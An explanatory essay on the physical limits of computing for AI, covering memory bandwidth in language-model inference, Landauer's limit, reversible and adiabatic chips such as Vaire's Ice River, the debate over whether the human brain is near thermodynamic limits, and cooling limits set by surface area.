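Today's language models can fit in memory and still be slowed by the time it takes to move data. A model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *A3C3*, a 2026 paper on designing AI hardware and software together, explains that for each new token the chip has to move the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory to the arithmetic units. These units then spend much of their time waiting for data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of current designs, concludes that memory limits the speed of language models more than arithmetic does.

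AI chips keep the weights in *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. In the comparison by Ma and Patterson, one stack holds 48 gigabytes and delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second at 40 watts. A flash card holds 4,096 gigabytes but delivers only 4 gigabytes per second at 50 watts. Reading the whole stack takes 29 milliseconds, and the whole card takes 17 minutes. Per watt, the card stores about 70 times as much data, while the stack delivers about 500 times as much per second.

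Suppose a processor has eight such stacks, all filled with the weights of one model, and has to read every weight for each token. It can then produce at most 34 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is. If each weight takes up one byte and needs one multiplication and one addition, the processor performs about 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP per second at that rate, roughly 0.3 percent of the 10^16 that a kilowatt of present hardware can perform.

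Operators avoid much of this waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. But the chip also has to read a record of each conversation's earlier tokens, and *AI+HW 2035* (2026) notes that this traffic grows with the length of the conversation. Many models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the reading, but these models usually have more weights in total, all of which have to fit in memory. Arithmetic is more often the limit during training and when a model first processes a user's text, because the chip can then handle many tokens in parallel.

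The imbalance has grown. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem by placing all the memory on the processor chip, where access is fast. Language models soon became too large for that memory, and both companies had to add external memory.

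One remedy is to stack the memory and processor. On a flat chip, the connections to memory run along the edges, but in a stack they can pass through the whole area between the layers. Placing the arithmetic units directly beneath existing high-bandwidth memory leaves the bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power by a factor of two to three, because the data travels a shorter distance. Custom stacks with more connections could also increase the bandwidth. However, a stack has less surface area for losing heat, and Ma and Patterson suggest running its processor at a lower clock speed and voltage to keep it cool. This would slow text generation only slightly, since the arithmetic units are mostly idle until data arrives.

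## How little heat can a computation give off?

Heat limits the speed of computers of every size, from a stacked chip to a data centre. A cooling system can remove heat only so fast, so a machine that gives off less heat per operation can perform more operations per second. An operation that erases information must give off a minimum amount of heat. Physicists know of no such minimum for operations that erase nothing, but nobody has yet built a useful computer that takes full advantage of them.

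### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 without checking. Before the reset, the cell has two possible states and therefore an entropy of k ln 2. Afterwards it has only one possible state, and its entropy is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, they gain this much entropy by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 K, the result is

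1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

Michael Frank, in *Introduction to Reversible Computing*, traces this limit to the physical principle that two different arrangements of particles never develop into the same arrangement. If each value of the bit corresponds to N arrangements, there are 2N possible arrangements before the reset and there must still be 2N afterwards. The bit is now 0 in all of them, so the difference between a former 0 and a former 1 remains only in the random motion of atoms, where nobody can recover it.

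The limit does not apply if the machine can use information stored elsewhere about the bit to reset it. Suppose a second cell holds a copy. The machine can flip the first cell when the copy is 1 and leave it alone when the copy is 0. The first cell then always ends at 0, and the copy still holds its original value, so no information is lost.

Ordinary logic gates lose information too. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Frank (2017), in *Fundamental Energy Limits and Reversible Computing Revisited*, gives the general rule that the loss equals the entropy of the inputs minus that of the outputs. If all four input pairs are equally likely, the input has an entropy of 2 bits and the output has 0.81. A gate that discards its inputs therefore loses 1.19 bits and gives off at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules of heat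 at room temperature.

At 3 K the limit for one bit is 2.9 × 10^-23 joules, a hundredth of the limit at 300 K. On Earth, running a computer this cold does not reduce the total heat, because a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature. Even an ideal refrigerator releases 100 joules at 300 K for each joule it removes at 3 K, so the total is again 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The total is lower only where the surroundings are also that cold, as in deep space.

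*Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a memory bit made of a single whirlpool of current in a superconductor at -269 °C. Flipping the bit takes an estimated five times the minimum energy. If that minimum is the Landauer limit at the device's own temperature, a flip takes about 2 × 10^-22 joules. Including the energy for cooling, the total would be five times the room-temperature limit with an ideal refrigerator, and about 70 times with a more realistic one that uses 1,000 joules per joule of heat removed.

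### Measuring the limit

Landauer's limit went untested for half a century because the heat is so small. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a full account of the first experiment to approach it, which the same team published in 2012. The experiment stored one bit in the position of a glass bead two micrometres wide, floating in water. A laser beam jumped between two spots about one micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second, creating two traps that could each hold the bead. The left trap stood for 0 and the right for 1.

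At full laser power, the ridge between the hollows was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance. To erase the bit, the team lowered the ridge to 2.2 kT over one second. They then moved the water past the laser so that drag from the water pushed the bead to the left with steadily growing force. Then they stopped the push and raised the ridge again. They followed the same steps whether the bead started on the left or the right.

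A camera tracked the bead to within five nanometres. From its movements and the known force of the water, the team calculated how much heat each run released, and they averaged a few hundred runs for each setting. Slower erasures released less heat. For a push that lasted t seconds, the results fitted

heat ≈ kT × (0.69 + 8.15 / t)

By this formula, a five-second push releases 2.3 kT of heat and a 40-second push releases 0.9 kT. When the team also fitted the minimum to the data, they got 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical 0.69 kT.

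The limit applies only to the average. In some runs the bead released less heat than the limit or even absorbed heat, because the random motion of the water pushed it the right way. The team left out runs in which the bead ended on the wrong side, though these were at most 5 percent of runs at the settings behind the formula. They also did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the ridge, which they estimated from simulations to be about a tenth of the limit.

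*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes the bead experiment as a first test with partial erasure. Its own apparatus simulates the two hollows by repeatedly measuring a particle's position and pushing it as real hollows would. *Logical and thermodynamical reversibility* (2023) lists further tests on tiny magnets and mechanical oscillators, and *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes one on a single atom.

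*Physical Foundations* also covers an experiment that moved electric charge through a resistor. When the movement erased no information, it released much less heat than kT ln 2. This matters more for the future of computing than another confirmation of the limit would, because it supports the claim that only erasure has to release a minimum amount of heat.

### Why ordinary chips give off far more

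A computer that released only kT ln 2 of heat per operation would be slow and unreliable. The bead formula gives a time of about two minutes per bit to get within 10 percent of the limit. Electrons move much faster than a glass bead in water, but they also release extra heat when a computer moves them quickly.

Reliability takes more energy than speed does. A signal, like a stored bit, needs much more energy than kT to withstand thermal noise. By the usual rule, an error rate of one in R requires a signal energy of kT × ln R. A chip with 10^10 signals that each switch 10^9 times a second for ten years has 3 × 10^27 chances of an error, so each signal needs about 63 kT if the chip is to make only one. Frank recommended 100 kT in 2005, for an error rate of about 4 in 10^44. He later told Luke Muehlhauser, in *Mike Frank on reversible computing*, that reliable irreversible devices must give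 off at least about 40 kT per operation. He thinks error-correcting codes do not help much, because the extra bits need energy too.

This margin has a weaker basis than the Landauer limit, which follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Frank calls the margin conventional wisdom that nobody has proved in general. He has simulated circuits in which each signal fluctuates wildly and only its long-term average carries the result. Such circuits might work with weaker signals.

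An ordinary chip turns all of a signal's energy into heat each time the signal changes. The signal is a voltage V on a wire, which stores charge like a small capacitor with capacitance C and energy ½CV². To change a 1 into a 0, a transistor connects the wire to ground, and the charge flows out through the transistor's resistance, which turns the stored energy into heat.

Real signals also carry much more energy than they need to stand out from noise. Frank estimates a minimum signal energy of 40 to 80 kT for the input of one small transistor, but about 40,000 kT for the complete signal in a practical circuit. The complete signal takes more energy because fast circuits use transistors 10 to 20 times wider than the minimum width, each signal has to drive several of them, and the wires need energy as well.

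| Heat per operation | Joules at 300 K | Operations per second on one kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit (0.69 kT) | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Reliable signal, low estimate (40 kT) | 1.7 × 10^-19 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Reliable signal, high estimate (100 kT) | 4.1 × 10^-19 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Signal in a practical circuit (40,000 kT) | 1.7 × 10^-16 | 6 × 10^18 |

Noise therefore limits irreversible chips to another two to three orders of magnitude of improvement, and they may not achieve all of it.

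Forecasts based on this margin have a poor record. In 2005 Frank estimated that only a factor of 100 remained and that conventional computers would stop improving by about 2015, at least at the level of individual devices. He allowed for another factor of 100 from specialised hardware. AI chips, which are specialised hardware, have kept getting faster since then.

### How to compute without erasing

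In *reversible computing*, every step can be undone, so the machine never has to erase a bit. A useful building block is the Toffoli gate, which acts on three bits, a, b and c. It flips c if a and b are both 1, and otherwise does nothing.

| a b c before | a b c after |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
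| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

Every row on the right occurs exactly once, so each output determines its input. If c starts at 0, it ends as a AND b. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits.

Longer calculations leave intermediate results behind. Suppose a machine has to work out whether a, b and d are all 1. It first uses a Toffoli gate to put a AND b into a spare bit, c. A second gate puts c AND d, the answer, into another spare bit, e. The machine no longer needs c, but resetting it without regard to its value would erase information, so the machine applies the first gate again, which returns c to 0. The calculation takes three gates instead of two and leaves only the inputs and the answer.

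In 1973 Charles Bennett proved that this method works for any computation. The machine keeps everything it would normally discard, copies the answer to separate memory, and then runs the whole program backwards to clear the rest. The only step that must use energy is preparing blank memory for the answer, which takes about kT per bit however long the program is. Freitas cites estimates that a conventional design erases 0.1 to 1 bit per gate in each cycle, while a reversible one could average less than 10^-4.

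Running backwards doubles the number of steps, and keeping the history takes memory. A program of 10^12 steps that normally discards one bit per step needs 10^12 spare bits, or 125 gigabytes. In 1989 Bennett showed how to save memory by taking more time. One way is to divide the program into a million segments of a million steps each. After each segment, the machine saves its current state and runs that segment backwards to clear its history. If a saved state takes 1,000 bits, the spare memory falls to about 10^9 bits. But the machine must later repeat the work to clear the saved states, so the total rises from 2 × 10^12 steps to 4 × 10^12.

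Lange and colleagues showed in 1997 that a reversible machine can work with about as much memory as an ordinary one, but their method takes far too long to be practical. Frank and a colleague proved that, for a limited class of machines, reversible computing must use some extra time or memory. These requirements don't make reversible computing impossible, but it has to save enough heat to justify the extra time or memory.

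Frank points out that an operation only needs to be reversible for the inputs that actually occur, so chip designers do not have to use Toffoli gates. For example, a gate made of ordinary transistors can write a OR b into a third bit without losing information, provided that bit is always 0 beforehand.

### The adiabatic law

A machine can be logically reversible and still waste all of its signal energy. To save that energy, it has to change its signals gradually. Ordinary chips connect a wire suddenly to the full supply voltage, and the charge releases heat as it drops through the difference. If the supply voltage instead rises slowly and stays just ahead of the voltage on the wire, the difference remains small throughout. For a wire with resistance R, a gradual change over a time t gives off roughly

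heat = CV² × RC / t

When t is 100 times RC, the heat is 2 percent of the ½CV² that a sudden change would waste. Doubling t halves the heat. The heat per reversible operation is thus proportional to the speed, a relationship called the *adiabatic law*.

A machine that runs at half speed gives off half as much heat per operation and performs half as many operations per second, so it needs a quarter of the power. Two such machines do as much work as the original with half the power. FirstPrinciples quotes Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the chip company Vaire Computing, making the same argument for AI, which can divide its work among many chips.

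How slowly a machine must run to get below the Landauer limit depends on its hardware. Frank estimated that a transistor technology from the 1990s released 0.77 electronvolts per operation for every thousand operations per second. The limit at room temperature is 0.018 electronvolts, so by the adiabatic law those transistors would have had to run slower than about 23 operations per second to get below it. In simulations, a mechanical logic made of rotating molecular parts, which nobody can build yet, released 4 × 10^-26 joules per cycle at 100 million cycles per second, more than 70,000 times below the limit.

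In the late 1970s Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls whose collisions would perform the logic. The balls would keep their energy, so the machine would escape the adiabatic law and could run at full speed without giving off heat. But Bennett found that the slightest disturbance would ruin it. Even the gravity of turbulent gas in the atmospheres of nearby stars would make the balls' motion random after about a hundred collisions.

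In *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, Earley (2022) proved that the law holds for any computer that exchanges heat with its surroundings. Thermal disturbances keep causing errors, and correcting them releases heat. Very frequent checks can suppress the errors, but the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit restricts how frequent the checks can be. Whether a machine corrects errors or suppresses them, its heat per operation multiplied by the time per operation cannot fall below a constant for that machine. The proof also implies that a machine's total speed grows more slowly than its volume. In a model of an isolated device, heat can fall much faster as the device slows down, but working computers do not stay isolated for long.

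### The heat that remains

Slowing down reduces heat only up to a point in real chips, because transistors never switch off completely. A small current always leaks through them, and it flows for longer when an operation is slower. If an operation takes time t, switching gives off a/t of heat and leakage gives off P × t, where a and P are constants of the hardware. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at 2√(aP), so cutting the leakage by a factor of 100 reduces this minimum only tenfold. Simulations of one of Frank's designs reached about 1 electronvolt per transistor per cycle, and leakage prevented it from going lower. This is still more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

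Frank (2022), in *The Reversible Computing Scaling Path*, suggests thicker insulation and cooling to 4 K to reduce leakage. Superconducting circuits are another option. A group at Yokohama National University has made reversible superconducting chips and confirmed that they compute correctly. Simulations, rather than measurements, indicate that the chips can give off less heat than even the Landauer limit for 4 K when running at about 10 million operations per second.

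Bennett's method clears a machine's memory by running its program backwards, but it cannot clear information from outside, because the machine cannot reverse the events it recorded. A robot that records an unpredictable event has a new random bit in memory, which it must either keep forever or erase, giving off at least the Landauer limit of heat. The same reasoning explains why Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, cannot produce free energy. Its memory fills with random observations, and erasing them takes at least as much energy as the sorting gains. Robin Hanson's 1992 paper *Reversible Agents* examines whether robots need to waste bits to see, talk and act.

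The amounts are small, however. If a camera records a billion unpredictable bits per second, erasing them takes at least 3 trillionths of a watt. Real images can be compressed into fewer bits because neighbouring points look alike. An ideal reversible agent would therefore give off little heat by observing the world, and its heat would come mainly from errors and from running at a useful speed.

### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

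Vaire Computing, a London company where Frank now works, has made the most prominent attempt to turn these ideas into a product. Its first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth as it does in a pendulum. The resonator raises and lowers the voltages gradually and recovers part of the energy for the next cycle.

Before Vaire's chip arrived, Clarke reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the company expected, based on simulations, to recycle half of the energy. In May 2025, Kahn reported in *Fortune* that Vaire's first tests suggested it could halve the electricity for many computations. Nobody had independently verified this at the time.

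The measured savings were smaller. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Ice River drew about 30 percent less energy in an August 2025 test than a regular chip performing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that a conventional driver wasted 1.41 times as much energy as the resonator when powering an adder, and 1.77 times as much when powering a simple array of capacitors. The resonator therefore cut the waste by 29 and 44 percent. The chip ran at 500 megahertz. Earley supplied the figures.

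Ice River therefore shows that a chip can recover energy at a practical speed, even after counting the losses in its own power supply. Earlier demonstrations often used an external supply and didn't count its losses. But a factor of 1.4 is small when signals in practical circuits have tens of thousands of times the energy of the Landauer limit. Earley told Clarke that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised, so the result is weak evidence of how a finished processor would perform.

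Vaire's first chip is one of a planned series of test chips, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, and Earley told Clarke that the second would concentrate on the logic. Vaire says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Savings of 29 to 44 percent on simple test circuits are weak evidence for that forecast. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* called the company's component promising but said more demonstrators must follow.

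### Sceptics and replies

Some sceptics argue that reversible computing is impossible in principle, and Frank reports that many of them rely on von Neumann's 1949 remark that each step of a computation must give off at least about kT of heat. He replies that von Neumann gave no analysis to support the remark and never published a proof. A decision whose outcome follows from its inputs creates no entropy, so it need not give off that heat.

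Others have cited Claude Shannon's theorems on the power needed to send a signal through noise. Frank searched Shannon's collected works and found that the theorems deal only with the power in the signal. A receiver could recover that power instead of turning it into heat. Frank has a list of about 15 attempted impossibility proofs and considers them all mistaken. The sceptics might describe their arguments differently, but the charge experiment and the lack of any accepted impossibility proof support his view.

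Timing is a more serious problem. In machines like the billiard-ball computer, signals have to meet at the right moment, and each collision magnifies small timing errors. Frank proposes using devices that receive signals one at a time, with clear gaps between them, and store information about what has already arrived. Timing errors would then add up instead of multiplying. His team has simulated a simple superconducting memory cell of this type and had one fabricated, but a complete computer would need many such parts working together.

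The most practical objection is cost. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) explain that adiabatic circuits have existed for more than 20 years but are not widely used because they are slow and need extra circuitry. An AND gate in one of Frank's designs needs 14 transistors instead of the standard six. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that packing slow chips closely together can make up for their speed but raises the cost. Erik DeBenedictis, who has worked with Frank, said Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anybody before it but still faced a challenge.

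Frank argues that the price of energy will probably never fall by orders of magnitude, while manufacturing could keep getting cheaper indefinitely. If so, running many slow reversible machines will eventually cost less than running a few fast irreversible ones. The argument is sound if hardware becomes that cheap. To cut the heat per operation by a factor of 1,000 only by running devices more slowly, an operator needs 1,000 times as many devices to do the same work, and advanced chips are far too expensive for that today.

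Frank also admitted to Muehlhauser that nobody has a complete, realistic model of a machine with many interacting parts that coasts through a long computation while losing almost no energy. A small diamond spinning in a vacuum loses very little, but it only repeats the same motion. Frank compares a reversible computer to a roller coaster on an extremely long, twisted track. He expects that engineers can build such a computer, mainly because every attempt to prove it impossible has failed.

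## Is the human brain already close to the limit?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If that is close to the practical limit of efficiency, an AI system that matches a person on 20 watts will gain little from better hardware at the same power. If brains are a million times less efficient than they could be, hardware can improve another millionfold after it matches them. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues that brains are close to the practical limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks they are about a factor of a million away from it. Cannell equates a gap of that size with perhaps two decades of progress in chips, or much less time if AI systems do the engineering.

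### What 20 watts could pay for

The brain works at about 310 K, where the Landauer limit is 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. Its power would therefore pay for at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

Cold air around the head does not change this figure. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel explains that the relevant temperature is that of the blood and skull, because the brain sheds its heat into them. Perhaps 40 percent of the 20 watts, by loose estimates, goes to keeping cells alive, which lowers the figure by less than a factor of two.

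*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) uses this calculation to cap the computing power a machine would need to do everything a brain can do. Carlsmith calls this the *limit method*. Whatever the brain is doing, it cannot erase more than 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If a computer needs at most one FLOP to reproduce the work behind each erasure, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second is enough. The cap is lower if the brain's work resembles ordinary arithmetic. An 8-bit FLOP erases at least eight bits, so 20 watts could power at most 9 × 10^20 of them per second. Present circuits for multiplying 8-bit numbers erase about 512 bits per multiplication, which lowers the cap to 10^19 FLOP per second.

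Carlsmith's direct estimate is much lower. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 *synapses*, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce, the whole brain needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21.

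The cap is useful for checking much higher estimates. A deep neural network model of a single nerve cell implies about 10^21 FLOP per second for the whole brain, and an even more detailed model implies very roughly 10^24. If the limit method is sound, matching the brain does not require 10^24 FLOP per second.

It is not a proof, because a system can in principle compute a great deal while erasing very little. Carlsmith's example is factoring a number that is the product of two primes. Each such number has only one pair of prime factors, so factoring it loses no information, but it can take an enormous number of FLOP. He therefore relied partly on experts, most of whom doubted that the brain works this way. Riedel gave the example of a rock flying at someone's head, where the brain has to reduce the trillions of photons reaching the eye to a decision to dodge left or right, discarding nearly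 all the information they carried.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, the physicist Wolpert accepts the calculation as a first pass, although he says no physics journal would publish it. The brain constantly takes in new information and contains several sources of heat, and a rigorous version would need a large research project. He still thinks that anyone who believes the brain's work takes far more than 10^22 FLOP per second has to address the calculation.

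### Ions and analogue signals

Yudkowsky bases his estimate on how nerve cells signal. Before it can fire again, a cell has to pump thousands of ions, or charged atoms, in and out of each stretch of its fibres. He concludes, in a passage Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, that the brain uses roughly 500,000 times as much energy for its computation as thermodynamics requires. He contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, which may be close to 100 percent efficient but has had more than 1.5 billion years to evolve.

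Carlsmith's figures allow a rough check of Yudkowsky's estimate. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, enough energy for about seven million bit erasures at the Landauer limit. If a FLOP needs only ten erasures, as Forethought assumes, the brain uses about 700,000 times the minimum energy. This agrees with Yudkowsky's estimate, but partly by luck, because the 10^15 figure could be too high or too low by a factor of a hundred.

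Cannell replies that no practical machine could compute at the Landauer limit. A signal with an energy of 0.02 electronvolts, roughly that limit, is wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong about one time in a hundred, and Cannell takes 1 electronvolt as the energy needed for high reliability. This is about 40 kT, the same as Frank's figure for reliable irreversible devices.

Cannell also argues that a synapse does much more than flip a bit. It multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength, representing numbers in analogue form by the amount of charge that flows. The charge arrives in separate carriers, and the random noise in a count of N carriers is about √N. To tell 256 levels apart, as an 8-bit number requires, the synapse therefore needs roughly 256², or 65,000, carriers. Cannell uses a figure of 100,000, which at 0.1 electronvolts each comes to 10,000 electronvolts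 per multiplication. If the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second, they use between 0.16 and 1.6 watts.

Cannell notes that about this many ions cross the membrane when a typical synapse passes on a signal. So, at least at synapses, the ions that look like waste could give the signal its precision. But his case depends heavily on the 8-bit figure. The direct measurements he cites found about 5 bits on average, which by the same rule take only about 1,000 carriers, a sixty-fourth as many as 8 bits. He answers that the most precise synapses account for most of the total energy because energy use rises so steeply with precision. He could be right, but the result then depends on how many very precise synapses the brain has.

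### The energy cost of wires

Most of a brain's volume consists of the fibres that connect its cells, and most of a chip consists of wires. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiny components that pass a bit along, each using the energy needed for a reliable signal, one electronvolt. He sets the length of each component at the wavelength of an electron with that energy, about one nanometre. The wire therefore uses 1.6 × 10^-19 joules per bit for each nanometre, which he rounds to 10^-19. A millimetre of wire then uses 10^-13 joules per bit, in line with measurements on real chips.

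For the brain, his figures imply a total fibre length of about a million kilometres, or 10^18 nanometres. With an average of 10 bits per second passing along it, the sum is

10 × 10^18 × 10^-19 = 1 watt

With weaker signals of 0.1 electronvolts, the result is 0.1 watts. The power the brain actually uses for nerve impulses is not far above this. Carlsmith cites an estimate that nerve impulses use 17 percent of the energy in grey matter. If that share held for the whole brain, they would use about 3 watts, but the true figure is probably lower because the share in white matter is much smaller.

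The same energy use per millimetre of wire explains why present AI chips use so much energy to run brain-sized models. Cannell assumes that such a model has 10^15 bits of weights and that a processor fetches all of them from memory chips three centimetres away on each pass through the model. Each pass then uses 3,000 joules in the wires alone, so a hundred passes per second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain stores its weights in the synapses that use them and sends only the outputs of its nerve cells over long distances. There are about 10,000 times fewer of these outputs than weights.

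That comparison holds up because it rests on the energy chip wires actually use, but the claim that physics requires this much energy is much weaker. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, and each switch between 0 and 1 volt, in either direction, turns ½CV², or 10^-13 joules, into heat. Ordinary circuit theory thus gives Cannell's number without Landauer's principle. Lowering the voltage to 0.1 volts cuts the loss a hundredfold according to circuit theory, but only tenfold according to Cannell's formula. Even at 0.01 volts, a millimetre of wire holds more than 2,000 kT, far above thermal noise. Noise sets a minimum energy for each signal, not for each nanometre it travels as in Cannell's formula. Chips use higher voltages mainly because their transistors cannot switch cleanly at 0.01 volts.

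Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply to Cannell by a LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil, gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space. It carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving. Light in optical fibres and current in superconductors also lose very little energy. Cannell had rejected both for the short connections that dominate a chip, because light's wavelength is too long to fit and he thinks superconductors will remain impractical for the foreseeable future. DaemonicSigil points out that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so a designer who accepts cooling could use them.

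### Which limit?

DaemonicSigil makes a similar objection to the extra energy Cannell attributes to reliability. Cannell cites Frank's formula for the energy *in* a signal, and in that part of his paper Frank temporarily assumes that erasing the bit turns all of this energy into heat. Physics requires only kT ln 2 of heat, however reliable the bit is. The glass-bead experiment supports this, since its slowest erasures gave off only a fraction of the energy of the barrier protecting the bit. Erasing that slowly would be useless in a fast computer, but the brain's parts are slow too. Cannell estimates that each synapse handles a signal only about once every two seconds, and an electronic machine working at that pace would have plenty of time to erase bits slowly.

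DaemonicSigil replies that a machine could multiply digitally instead of by analogue means. Erasing two 8-bit inputs takes at least 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts, thousands of times less than the analogue method uses. Cannell calls this nonsense because it ignores reliability and everything inside a real multiplier. He estimates that, with its transistors and wires included, a digital multiplier uses about as much energy as an analogue one at 8 bits.

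The gap between the two sides is easier to understand in terms of what a rival machine would have to do for each FLOP. The table assumes the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 8-bit multiplications per second.

| Rival machine | Joules per multiplication | Improvement over the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Erases 10 bits at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^-20 | 700,000 times |
| Erases 512 bits at the Landauer limit | 1.5 × 10^-18 | 13,000 times |
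| Erases 512 bits at 1 electronvolt each | 8 × 10^-17 | 240 times |
| Works in analogue, with Cannell's 1 watt for wires | 2.6 × 10^-15 | 8 times |

The first and last rows differ by almost five orders of magnitude, although the brain is the same in both, so Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree much less about brains than about which machine to compare them with. Only the first two rows use thermodynamic limits. The others add assumptions about how people build computers, and the last also assumes that a competing machine has to copy the brain's analogue method and its million kilometres of wiring. Cannell thinks a brain could be perhaps ten times narrower, which would shorten the wires and save energy, if its builders could keep it cool.

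Both physicists expect the brain to be far from the Landauer limit. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that cells sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. The nerves that tell a leg to kick also use far more energy than the message requires. Engineers have come close to the limit only with special-purpose devices, and he thinks it reasonable to guess that evolution has not brought a whole brain close to it either.

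Wolpert is a little more open to the idea that the brain is efficient. He calculated that ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, come within about two orders of magnitude of Landauer's bound, so evolution can produce efficient computation. The brain also uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should strongly favour efficiency. But he expects nerve cells to do much worse than ribosomes, because they use such complicated machinery to send one bit along a fibre, and he says he does not know.

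Judgements about how close chips are to the limit also depend on which limit is used. Wolpert put silicon computers seven or eight orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit, while Cannell puts modern graphics processors one or two orders of magnitude from the practical limit for an irreversible machine doing the same logic at the same speed.

### What the two sides accept

When commenters pressed him, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" instead of thermodynamic limits. He accepts that reversible computers could eventually be far more efficient than brains. DaemonicSigil allows that the brain may be the most efficient computer anyone could build, but says the reason would be engineering, not thermodynamics. Among the physicists, Riedel considers reversible computing viable in principle, while Wolpert doubts that it saves energy, because a machine has to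 erase its stored history before it can be used again. Riedel's position is stronger here, because Bennett's method avoids most of that erasure by running the program backwards.

The remaining disagreement is about how soon anybody could build such hardware. Cannell was arguing against a scenario in which an AI system improves itself within hours or days on the chips it already has. Nobody can replace a data centre's wiring in that time, so a limit on conventional chips is the right one to use. The limit is a much weaker argument against an AI system that has years to design new hardware. To rule out large gains in that case, Cannell would have to show that superconducting and optical wires will stay impractical and that nobody will find another alternative.

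### More than 20 watts

All of these comparisons hold power constant, but an AI developer can use more power than an animal does. A machine that does the work of one brain at a thousandth of its efficiency needs 20 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs two dollars an hour, and a one-gigawatt data centre could run 50,000 of them. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* raised the same objection, calling $2,000 a year for each AI agent "nothing". The reader granted that chips and buildings would add to the cost, and suggested that energy might matter more if everything except electricity became much cheaper. Efficiency also matters more for a robot that has to carry its own battery.

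More power can also make a machine run faster. Cannell estimates that an electronic equivalent of the brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's pace of a thousand steps per second. At a billion steps per second it would use 10 megawatts, so a gigawatt could run a hundred such machines, each a million times faster than a brain. A machine this fast could be as small as a brain only with extraordinary cooling, because if it could lose heat only by radiation, 10 megawatts would make its surface hotter than the Sun's.

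## Why does surface area limit a machine more than volume does?

A computer produces heat throughout its volume, but the heat can leave only through its surface. A machine ten times larger in every dimension has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the surface, so each square metre has to pass ten times as much heat. Beyond a certain size, adding more hardware that runs at the same speed makes the machine overheat.

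### The largest sphere that can cool itself

In empty space there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a machine can cool only by radiation. Each square metre of an ideal black surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. A sphere of radius R that produces P watts per cubic metre generates (4/3)πR³P watts in total and radiates 4πR²σT⁴. The two are equal when

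R = 3σT⁴ / P

This is the largest radius the sphere can have without getting hotter than T.

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg's essay on planet-sized computers, sets the temperature T at 3600 K, above which he expects any material made of molecules to melt. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a round figure for processor chips, the sphere can have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. At the power density of a human brain, about 0.0143 watts per cubic centimetre, the maximum radius is 2 kilometres.

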